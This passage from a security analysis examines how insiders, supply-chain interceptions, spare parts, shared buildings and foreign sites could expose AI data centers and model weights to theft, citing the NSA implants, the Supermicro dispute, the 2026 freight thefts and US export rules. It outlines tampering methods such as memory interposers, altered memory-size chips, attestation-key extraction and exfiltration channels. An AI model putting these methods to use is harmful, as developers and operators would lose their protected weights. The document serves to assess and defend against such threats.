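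Even a small cluster can involve more than one company. Five organizations shared one monitoring system for Lablup's 504-GPU cluster: a telecoms company, an AI developer, Lablup itself, Nvidia's Korean branch and a storage supplier. Not all five necessarily had access to the building. But when several employers send people to the same room, a guard or technician is less likely to know who belongs there.

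Staff also change often. Per Scholas' *The talent gap threatening AI infrastructure* cites a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, in which nearly two-thirds of operators had trouble keeping staff or finding qualified candidates. Turnover was highest among junior facilities employees, who look after power and cooling. According to NetChoice, operators train entry-level technicians themselves and don't require a degree. Staff shortages and turnover can weaken security indirectly. An operator that is short of staff has a reason to rush background checks, and every departure adds a former employee who knows the building.

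### Vetting, escorts and working in pairs

IAPS called for a dedicated standard because none existed, and operators rely on general ones. The large cloud companies hold certificates for one of these, the international standard ISO 27001. It calls for background checks on new staff, and its accompanying guidance recommends against unsupervised work in secure areas. An auditor can confirm that a company has such rules, but it is harder to confirm that two people were actually present during a night shift. A background check on a new employee also cannot reveal a bribe that the person accepts a year later.

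Amazon's public description of its data centers goes further than the standard. Employees must give a business reason for access, which is limited to the areas and period they need. Visitors sign in, and authorized staff escort them. The policy is sensible, but how well it protects the servers depends on whether the escort can recognize tampering.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China had helped to maintain cloud systems that Microsoft ran for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised them and entered their commands, but many of the escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers and couldn't tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report. The engineers had worked over a network and touched no hardware, but an escort who doesn't know what the inside of a server should look like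 similarly can't tell whether a technician is tampering with it.

A strict rule that two qualified people attend every repair would cost little compared with the hardware. It would add ten technicians to the ten in the estimate above, at $150,000 each or $1.5 million a year, while 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. Delays and the shortage of qualified staff are probably bigger obstacles than wages. Even so, SL5 is the only level at which RAND requires supervision of everyone who enters, so a site could reach the lower levels and still let a technician work alone.

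Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a CISA definition of insider risk that includes unintentional harm. It would cover a technician who unknowingly installs a spare part that someone else has altered. Lee recommends limiting access to trusted people, but that does not help in this case, because the technician is honest. A second technician would probably miss the alteration too.

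### What each job makes possible

The table compares six jobs at a large site. It describes the usual division of labor, which differs between operators.

| Job | Time near the machines | Usual software access | Who might notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Daily, with servers open | Test and repair tools, sometimes the management controllers | Colleagues, camera operators, whoever checks repairs against instructions |
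| Manufacturer's engineer | Occasional, for difficult faults | Diagnostic tools and firmware | The escort, if qualified |
| Cleaner or guard | Daily, with servers closed | None | Other guards, staff who see a machine go offline |
| Construction worker on a live site | Daily, but normally outside the halls in use | None | Guards between the finished and unfinished parts |
| Site manager | Whenever they choose | Little, but can often approve access for others | Head office, the manager's own staff |
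| Senior executive | Rare | None needed, since others carry out the work | Employees who receive the orders |

**Technicians** have the best opportunity and a built-in excuse, but normally no control of the host's software.

**Manufacturers' engineers** fix faults that the operator's own staff can't. They bring their own tools and parts, and they may install firmware. They also visit several operators, so a spy agency that recruits one could reach machines at more than one company. But they come only when something breaks, they can't easily choose which server they work on, and the operator knows who worked on it.

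**Cleaners and guards** spend long hours in the building, often at night. Anyone opening a running server would have to pull it out of the rack and probably switch it off. Monitoring software would report this within minutes, and a cleaner would have no excuse for it. A guard may be more useful as an accomplice than as the person who opens the server, since guards watch the cameras and decide whom to let in.

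**Construction workers** can work near running servers because AI campuses open one building at a time. At Abilene in 2025, thousands of people were still building while the first halls already ran servers for OpenAI. Construction workers are spread across many subcontractors and often stay only a few weeks, so thorough vetting would be slow. They could tamper most easily before a hall is finished, when the cameras and locks may not be working yet. But the servers usually haven't been installed by then, so an attacker would have to tamper with the cables, power or cooling.

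**Site managers** could help someone tamper with a server by approving a visitor, assigning a particular technician to a night shift or accepting an explanation for a camera that was switched off. These decisions are part of the job, so junior staff have little reason to question them. A large cloud company can reduce the risk by sending door and repair records to people elsewhere who don't report to the manager. In a small hosting company, the manager may be the person who reviews those records.

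**Senior executives** have the least direct access to servers, despite having the most authority. They probably couldn't find the right rack or install a device in it themselves, so they depend on employees to do both.

### Thefts and break-ins

Thieves have robbed data centers with help from inside. In December 2017 and January 2018, they took about 600 computers used for mining bitcoin from data centers in Iceland. Police arrested 11 people, including a security guard. In December 2007, robbers dressed as police officers got into a Verizon data center in London, tied up the staff and left with equipment.

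These thieves wanted hardware they could use or sell, and the owners soon noticed it was gone. Someone who fits an interposer removes nothing and needs the server to keep working. The robberies are therefore good evidence that people can get into data centers by deception or with a guard's help, but poor evidence of how often anyone secretly tampers with a server. An operator finds a hidden device only if somebody looks for one, and might then prefer not to disclose it.

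### Elon Musk in Sacramento

In a well-documented case, Elon Musk overrode procedure at a Sacramento data center in December 2022, about two months after he bought Twitter. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes the episode. Twitter paid more than $100 million a year to keep thousands of racks of servers in the building, which was run by the Japanese company NTT. Musk wanted to move them to Portland, Oregon, but one of his managers said a safe move would take six to nine months.

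Musk flew to Sacramento the next day with two of his cousins and arrived at night without an appointment. A Twitter employee let them in, although each server room required an eye scan to enter. The employee said contractors would have to lift the floor panels and disconnect the power. Musk borrowed a pocketknife from his bodyguard, pried up a panel, crawled under the floor and pulled out the plugs himself.

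His team then hired a cheap moving company and took away more than 700 racks in three days. Two of the movers had no identification, which made it hard to sign them in. Twitter's rules required users' data on the servers to be erased before a move, but the team learned this only after unplugging the machines, so they padlocked the trucks instead.

The eye scanner worked as designed, but someone with permission put Musk's authority ahead of procedure and opened the door for him. Refusing the boss would have taken courage, since he had dismissed about half of Twitter's staff the month before.

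But Musk was openly removing his own company's servers, and NTT had no obvious reason to protect Twitter from its owner. A cloud company executive who wanted a customer's weights would be asking employees to help steal from that customer, and more of them might refuse.

An executive planning a theft might need fewer people than Musk, who used a team of movers to empty a server hall. One technician and one administrator might be enough to extract an attestation key, and both might believe they were running a hardware test. The Sacramento employees knew what Musk was doing and still let him do it, so it would be unwise to count on two people to object to something that looked routine.

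## Tampering with hardware in transit, in spare parts and after removal

An attacker who can't recruit anyone at a data center can try to alter the hardware before it gets there. The operator's staff then carry the altered part past the guards and install it. At least one state agency has done this with network equipment. In 2026, criminals stole truckloads of data center hardware on American roads. There is no public case of anyone altering an AI server to copy a model.

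### From the factory to the scrapyard

Many companies handle an AI server. Contract manufacturers assemble the circuit boards, often in Taiwan or China. An integrator fits boards, processors and memory into servers and racks, tests them and hands them to a freight company. The racks may then wait in a warehouse until the operator has enough power and floor space. Once a server is in use, technicians install spare parts and send broken ones back. After some years, the server goes to a reseller or a recycler.

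The table shows typical checks, which vary between companies.

| Stage | What an outsider could do | Usual checks | What the checks could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly | Add or swap a component, or change the design files | Cameras compare each board with the design; electrical tests | A change that is already in the design files |
| Integration into racks | Fit an altered module or load altered firmware | Load tests, serial numbers, firmware versions | A device that doesn't disturb the server |
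| Shipping | Open a crate and reseal it | Seals, GPS trackers, sometimes escorts | Copied seals, false coordinates |
| Storage | Alter or swap parts with little time pressure | Locks, cameras, stock counts | A swap that leaves the count unchanged |
| Installation | Pose as the supplier's installer | Visitor checks, startup tests, attestation | A device between two genuine parts |
| Replacement parts | Slip an altered part into the spares | Part numbers, repeated load tests | An altered part that works |
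| Return for repair | Read the data on a part, or alter it before it comes back | Staff remove the drives; the repair shop tests the part | Data in other chips, changes made after the test |
| Scrapping | Buy the equipment and search it for data | Staff erase or shred the drives | Drives that nobody listed |

Most of these checks are meant to catch theft, counterfeits and faults. A counterfeit memory module often fails under load, but a spy agency would make sure its module worked.

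Attestation helps more with some parts than with others. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that attestation can confirm that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Dell sells a service that records the identifiers of a server's components in a signed certificate at the factory, so the customer can compare them with the machine that arrives. This should expose a swapped part but may not expose an interposer, which needs no identifier of its own and sits in front of a genuine module that still reports the right serial number.

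An inspector who takes the cover off and looks at the memory slots has a better chance of finding tampering. At ten minutes per server, inspecting the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 GPUs would take about 2,080 hours, roughly one person's working year. The inspector would still miss a chip altered inside its normal package.

Buyers may find it hard to demand better checks from suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that customers have less bargaining power because only a few companies make the main AI hardware. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky and wants governments to map and then reduce the industry's dependence on them, but the US government has shelved proposed limits on Chinese equipment. The NIST draft on AI data centers describes hardware supply-chain threats but leaves supply chains and personnel to a related initiative, according to *A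 New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

### Interception by the NSA

The best evidence of interdiction (intercepting hardware on its way to the buyer to alter it) comes from an internal US National Security Agency newsletter that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked. In NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a manager describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff from its hacking unit installed "beacon implants", which later contacted the agency over the internet. They then repackaged the devices and sent them on to the buyer.

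The manager called these some of the unit's most productive operations, because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. One set of devices was bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which planned to use them in the country's internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon sent a signal to the agency. The agency then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone, and began to copy records of who called whom and from where.

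This is strong evidence because the agency was describing its own work to its own staff. But such newsletters are meant to celebrate successes, and this one omits how many implants never called back and how many buyers found them.

Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* reports that Glenn Greenwald, the journalist who published the document, wrote that the agency repackaged the devices with a factory seal. An intact seal is therefore little reassurance against a capable state. Cisco, whose box appeared in the newsletter's photographs, reviewed the allegations in its *Customer Recommendations* and found no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company started shipping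 equipment to fake addresses. A fake address can hide which customer ordered a router, but it would do less to hide the customer for a convoy of racks bound for a campus that the press has already linked to a single AI developer.

Like American intelligence, German and French intelligence have run supply-chain operations, according to Snowden documents reported by The Intercept. The documents also include American assessments that China was adept at corrupting firmware at the factory.

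### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

A more recent case involves AI servers. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they suspected would be illegally diverted to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others, who worked in the supply chain, knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

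The trackers were usually in the packaging. But two of the five people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips, which had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers.

Reuters couldn't establish how often the authorities did this, and its supply-chain sources didn't know who inserted the devices or where on the route. Dell said it was unaware of any such government program, Nvidia said it didn't install secret trackers, and Supermicro declined to comment on the authorities' actions. The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, but they include people on both the enforcement and supply-chain sides, and investigators had used trackers on other restricted goods for decades.

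If the sources are right, a state has hidden electronic devices inside AI servers on their way to a buyer. Hiding a tracker is still much easier than hiding an interposer, because a tracker only has to send its location and doesn't have to connect to the server's circuits or keep up with its memory. The resellers' experience also shows that a buyer who expects a device and searches for it can find one.

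### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company whose customers included Apple and Amazon. If the report is true, the operation was much more ambitious than the NSA's, because the chips were added at the factory.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract it. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, also called for a retraction and pointed out that Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract* (2018).

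Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*. According to Data Center Dynamics, one source told Bloomberg that the chip he knew of was "architected onto the final device", not crudely added by someone with a soldering iron in a hotel room. Bloomberg also alleged that US officials had left many suspect servers unaltered so that China wouldn't realize they knew. Jay Tabb, a former FBI official, said on the record that China had been doing this sort of thing for a long time, but declined to discuss details of the FBI's investigation. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

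Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's second article a "mishmash" of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm" the incident. Security Informed reports that Supermicro also said it had never found a malicious chip, even after hiring an outside firm to look. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, thought the article left the matter unresolved.

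Eight years after the first story, nobody has made public an altered board, an X-ray of one or an independent laboratory's analysis. Supermicro has sold many boards, and a researcher who found a spy chip on one would become famous. The lack of a specimen is therefore strong evidence against a large operation, but weaker evidence against a handful of altered boards that investigators seized and kept secret.

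Supermicro also argued that the attack was practically impossible because no single employee, team or contractor had the complete motherboard design, and an outsider without it couldn't make a chip that worked with the board's management controller. The Register (2018) still found it plausible that China would spend what such an operation required, given who used the boards. A state could also steal design files from several teams. Supermicro's argument doesn't apply to memory interposers, because the industry publishes the standard for memory slots so that any company's modules will fit.

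### The freight thefts of 2026

Thieves stole more than $100 million of computing equipment in transit in the United States between June 2026 and early autumn, according to an NBC investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The stolen equipment included servers, memory modules, drives and routers. Many of the thieves began by breaking into freight brokers' online accounts, which let them read cargo lists and schedules and pose as a trucking company.

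In two cases, a car struck the vehicle escorting a shipment, and the truck drove on without its escort. One truck was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia, and its escorts included off-duty police officers. The other was carrying about $10 million of rack components to Texas. The tracking application for the Texas load showed apparently faked coordinates, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*.

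Other thefts took less effort. According to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, a truck disguised as a food carrier's collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland on August 29, and police did not receive a report of the theft until September 13. Earlier, in July 2025, thieves in Reno, Nevada, hitched their own tractor to a trailer left overnight in a lot with no fence or guard. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* suggests that someone had told them what was inside.

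All these thieves apparently wanted to sell the goods, and investigators think they often had overseas buyers before the theft. A spy agency tampering with servers would instead need them to reach the customer on time and in good condition. In late September 2026, thieves took two trailers from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company, but abandoned them within a day. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they had broken open the backs and found only sand, which the company used as test weight. A customer would question computers delivered in a trailer in that state.

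The thefts show that some shipments are poorly protected, though they are not evidence that anyone alters servers in transit. An intelligence service could use the same hacked broker account that helps a thief choose a truck to learn which racks are going to which campus. Faked coordinates could hide a stop of several hours. David Warrick of Overhaul, a company that manages supply-chain risk, told NBC that criminal groups had recruited drivers and warehouse operators, and a state could presumably recruit the same people.

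Trackers are still worth having. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that police found a stolen trailer near Chicago in June 2026 because its hidden GPS device kept transmitting after the thieves changed the license plate.

### What an altered part still needs

If an attacker alters a part in advance, nobody has to enter the data center with equipment or explain why a server is open. The attacker can do the delicate work in a laboratory and test it for months on an identical machine.

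The device does have to work unattended in very little space, whereas TEE.fail's recording equipment filled a briefcase. It also can't record everything. A common type of DDR5 module makes 4,800 million transfers of 8 bytes each second at full speed, or

4.8 × 10⁹ × 8 = 38.4 gigabytes a second,

which would fill a one-terabyte drive in 26 seconds. The device has to record the right moment, and the TEE.fail researchers could arrange that only because they controlled the operating system.

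An implant must then get the data it captures out of the data center. The NSA's implants sat in equipment that carried internet traffic, so a beacon could reach the agency. A memory interposer has no network connection, so it would need help from software on the server, a radio signal strong enough to leave a building full of metal racks, or a person to collect it. An attestation key is tiny, so even a very slow channel would be enough to send one.

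The altered part also has to end up in the right machine. Altering more parts makes it more likely that one reaches a useful server, but also that somebody finds one. An attacker's odds are much better at a campus that serves a single developer, where almost any server might be useful.

A foreign state could get around most of these limits by combining the altered part with a remote break-in. Hackers who took over the host's software could control what data reached the device and send the key out over the network. Both operations are difficult and would have to succeed on the same server, but neither requires a visit to the building. A developer that counts on guards to keep interposers out should therefore also ask how the operator inspects the hardware it buys.

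### Spare parts

Replacement parts are easier to overlook than new servers. They often arrive in small parcels, and a technician with a broken machine wants to fit them quickly. An operator that can't get a part from the manufacturer may buy it from a broker who knows little about where it has been. This risk grows when memory is scarce. Investigators quoted by IBTimes UK believe stolen components enter grey markets.

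An attacker can alter a memory module without adding a circuit board. In the 2024 BadRAM attack, researchers changed the data on the small chip that reports each module's memory size to the computer. The false size gave them access to protected memory. A visual inspection would not have caught the change, but AMD's startup check now blocks the attack.

An attacker who alters a single spare part is unlikely to succeed. Based on Meta's Llama 3 figures, a site with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 80 memory modules a year. If the site keeps 400 in stock and technicians pick them at random, one altered module has about a 20 percent chance of being installed within a year. Even then, it might go into a server that never runs the model the attacker wants.

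An attacker with a helper in the stockroom could do better, because the helper could hand the module to a particular technician on a particular night. An operator can make this harder by buying spares only from the manufacturer, keeping them locked up and recording which module went into which server.

### What returned and discarded parts retain

Memory poses the least risk of any part that leaves the building, because DIMMs and HBM lose their contents without power. *Lest We Remember* (2008) found that ordinary memory chips kept their contents for seconds to minutes after losing power, and longer when cooled. A module is therefore empty after a day with a courier, unless someone has added a chip that stores data. An operator that suspects tampering should examine a failed module before returning it.

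Drives keep their contents for years. A server's drives may hold a copy of the model's weights, and the storage system holds checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model. Encryption makes a discarded drive useless to a thief as long as the key was never stored on it. Without encryption, staff have to erase the drive, which may be impossible if it has failed. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell service contracts that let customers keep and destroy failed drives.

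The bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold equipment to another company, and some of it turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on it. In 2022 the bank's wealth management business paid $35 million to settle a case over this with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A frontier developer would probably encrypt its weights, but the cloud company, rather than the developer, hires the recycler.

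Motherboards and network switches also have permanent memory, though much less of it. A management controller may keep passwords, network addresses and fault logs. This memory doesn't contain the model, but a password an operator has used on thousands of machines would help a hacker trying to take over a host.

Someone who buys a retired Intel processor can still extract an attestation key from it, so a developer that keeps a list of approved processors has to remove each one when the operator retires it or sends it for repair. The developer should also add new machines to the list only after they arrive, in case they are stolen in transit.

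## Shared buildings and sites in foreign countries

A developer that inspects its own hardware may still have to keep it in a building it shares with people it didn't choose. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from the servers of a Chinese company that must obey China's intelligence laws. They think a spy there could walk in and plant a device, which would be easier than a complicated hack. Their argument covers neighboring tenants, landlords, local contractors and host states, but these groups have access to very different things.

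### What each party can reach

A neighboring tenant has a badge for the building and a key to its own cage. Its staff can see through the mesh which servers the developer uses and when people work on them. Cages may share the space under a raised floor or the cable trays overhead, so a neighbor might be able to reach a cable. But to install an interposer, the neighbor would have to enter the developer's cage, take a server out of service and open it in front of the cameras. It would also need control of the server's software.

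A neighbor could more discreetly leave a receiver in its own cage to pick up electromagnetic signals from the developer's machines. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against this. Still, public experiments have extracted only small neural networks this way, with a probe close to the chip. Extraction would be much harder with a receiver several meters away, among hundreds of other servers.

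The landlord controls the doors, cameras, power and cooling, so it can let someone into a tenant's cage at night and delete the footage. It also usually runs the room where tenants' cables connect to those of telecoms companies, and could tap them there. A careful developer encrypts all data that leaves its cage. It should also encrypt traffic on cables between its own rooms, because the links inside an AI cluster often carry unencrypted data. The landlord can tell from power and cooling readings when a cluster is busy, but can't learn anything useful about the weights from them.

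Local contractors may work for the landlord, the operator or a tenant. A contractor who maintains the building's chillers has no reason to open a server, unlike a repair technician. But liquid cooling runs pipes up to the racks, so the people who fix those pipes work next to the servers.

Contractors can also disrupt servers from outside the server room. In October 2023, a contractor upgrading the cooling at an Equinix data center in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal that closed some valves. The building overheated, and DBS and Citibank customers lost online banking for hours. Someone who did this on purpose could take a developer's servers offline and bring repair crews into the server room, which would give a spy some cover.

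The host state can get to the servers without an access badge. It licenses the guards, issues visas to foreign engineers, inspects shipments at customs, and may have the legal power to make the landlord open a door. It can also use hackers to take over a server's software, which would be much harder for a neighbor or a contractor.

### How common shared buildings are

Shah and Feldman write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives a matching share of 20 percent at the end of 2025, but for data center capacity, which is only roughly the same as computing power.

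That 20 percent leaves out the halls that large cloud and internet companies lease. According to CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, which breaks down Synergy's data, those halls hold another 22 percent of the world's capacity, the cloud and internet companies' own buildings hold 26 percent, and other companies' premises hold 32 percent. Landlords therefore house about 42 percent, twice Shah and Feldman's figure. But a company that leases a whole hall doesn't share it with other tenants, so more developers have to worry about landlords than about other tenants.

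The 90 percent figure has no equally clear source. It may be true almost by definition, since a "public" data center usually means one that rents space to outsiders. Both figures can be right because a count of buildings counts a small colocation site the same as a giant cloud campus. Neither figure shows how many buildings hold both a Chinese tenant and an American developer's frontier weights, which is the number that matters most for the argument.

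Shah and Feldman make it plausible that Chinese and American companies share data center buildings in Southeast Asia, though they don't name one. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on facilities there, American companies want space in the same markets, vacancies are close to zero, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

The opening example is a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024. According to the New York Times, Microsoft had warned the government about the site, partly because it was close to a Microsoft data center. The two companies did not share a building. Officials said that equipment at the site could be used for spying, but did not publicly accuse the owners of spying.

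### How easily a neighbor or technician could get in

Shah and Feldman say a tenant or technician with consistent access "could easily bypass" keycard doors, cameras and access logs to plant surveillance gear nearby or swap in altered parts. This is a fair claim about technicians, because the doors open for anyone with a repair to do and the log records an ordinary visit. It is much less convincing about tenants, whose keycards open the building but not the developer's cage, and who would have no excuse for being inside the cage. A tenant could more easily plant a device nearby, but it would probably capture only encrypted traffic or faint signals.

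They also warn that flaws in virtualization software can let one tenant see into another's systems. This risk applies to cloud customers on the same physical server, whereas colocation tenants mainly share power, cooling and network connections.

Tampering may well be easier overseas, and IAPS expects data centers outside the West to be especially vulnerable. But American sites may not offer much protection. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that all the new data centers then planned in the United States were vulnerable to Chinese spying. Both claims can be true, since data centers can be vulnerable in the United States and more so elsewhere. A developer choosing between two buildings would learn more about the risk from how repairs are supervised at each one than from which country it is in.

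### Frontier models in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

The largest foreign project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI is a partner in its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The landlord and the host state's security services answer to the same man, so a developer there can't count on the landlord to resist the state.

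The partners in Stargate UAE said in May 2025, when they announced the project, that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. They have said little about who will employ the guards and technicians. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, so the site may hold few or no model weights so far.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was already using its AI chips in the UAE to offer frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which puts those models' weights in the country. It was also adding 200 megawatts of capacity there through Khazna, a data center company that belongs to G42.

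Amazon began offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most capable model, from its Singapore region in August 2024. The Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, has become one of Southeast Asia's largest data center hubs. One of Johor's main data center landlords, DayOne, was the international arm of the Chinese company GDS until the end of 2024, and GDS kept a large stake. A Chinese-linked landlord is a more serious concern than a Chinese neighbor because the landlord controls who can enter the building.

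| Site | Who owns the building | Who runs the servers | Who employs the staff | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Apparently the G42 group | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | Not public | Planned |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Khazna for the latest expansion | Microsoft | Not public | Yes |
| Amazon in Singapore | Not public | Amazon | Not public | Yes, since at least 2024 |
| Johor | Landlords such as DayOne, and some cloud companies | Tenants and cloud companies | Varies | Not publicly known for American developers |

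War has complicated the plans for the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026, cutting power and setting off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. Reuters' sources say the UAE will now probably spread the campus over several sites and may put some of it underground. This should make the project harder to destroy, but the weights could be harder to protect because each additional site needs its own guards and technicians. Urgent repairs after an attack would also bring in many outsiders, with little time to vet them.

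### Whether American operation is enough

The US government defends the Gulf sites largely by pointing to who runs them. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centers in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to Reuters. In November 2025 the department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 told Reuters that it continuously reviews the project to meet the security standards expected of critical infrastructure.

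An American operator controls the servers' software and can choose its own technicians, so a landlord who opened a server would still lack the administrator access that the TEE.fail attack requires. The UAE also depends on the United States for chips and would risk losing its supply if it were caught stealing a model.

The public arguments are mostly about stolen chips. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed fears of smuggling by pointing out that server racks are huge and that an inspector could simply count them. Counting racks would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights. Having an American company operate the data center also doesn't determine who guards the building, since the company can hire local contractors.

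Brookings raises two further objections. The host country may be able to use its laws to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. It may also gain leverage over the United States once American companies have spent billions of dollars on sites they can't easily move. The United States would then have more to lose from a dispute, which would weaken its threat to cut off chips.

Brookings says the risk depends on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what the site does, and how closely the host's interests match those of the United States. It doesn't conclude that developers should avoid foreign sites. The project has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers abroad, but the distinction is sensible. A developer could serve an older model from Abu Dhabi and keep its newest weights elsewhere, although customers in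 the region would then get a slower connection or a weaker model.

### The American rules of January 2025

The United States briefly had detailed rules for foreign buildings that hold frontier weights. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced controls on advanced chips and on the unpublished weights of certain models.

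AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out where approved companies could store those weights. They could use sites in the United States and 18 allied countries, which did not include the UAE, Singapore or Malaysia. They could use a site in most other countries only if a company from the United States or one of the allies owned or operated it. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were off limits. By January 15, 2026, each site outside the allied group also had to meet these conditions, among others:

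- a guard patrol around the clock, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response
- no windows in the core server areas
- software and hardware that detect and defeat tampering
- storage of the weights on devices that no other organization uses
- vetting of everyone with unescorted access, which excluded former employees of the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country
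- an annual assessment by an accredited outside firm

Companies also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second,

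or about 230 megabytes an hour. It is more than 500 times the rate RAND suggests for researchers who work with the weights.

The rule required separate devices but not separate buildings, so a Chinese company could in principle have rented the adjacent cage. The vetting would have made this awkward, though, because anyone who had worked for a Chinese company needed extra checks before getting unescorted access to the data center.

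The AI diffusion rule also addressed how landlords and operators divide responsibility. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), the agency recognized that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power. A chip owner that couldn't vouch for every requirement had to name the other companies involved and obtain signed certifications from them. A landlord that supplied the guards would therefore have had to make written commitments to the US government.

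### What replaced them

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, even though the Commerce Department was operating as if it had already rescinded it. GAO also concluded that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

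After a long delay, the agency sent a draft replacement for White House review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official told Reuters that the proposal never got past an early draft, Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports.

The administration had meanwhile shelved restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for data centers in the United States. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, which carries a Reuters report from February 2026, links this to the October 2025 trade truce and a coming meeting between the two presidents. Two sources said that after the truce, the office that polices foreign technology was told to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it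 was actively using its powers against risks from foreign technology. David Feith, a former Trump official, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Feith was talking about remote control, but a supplier whose equipment needs regular service can also send engineers into the building.

In November 2026, the agency issued a new rule that formally rescinded the old one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rescission covers the program for approved data centers, which contained the security conditions for stored weights. The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide them with more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote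 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries also need a license, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. As with the Gulf agreements, the government is relying on American companies to protect the hardware.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency used to say its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that the agency had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it.

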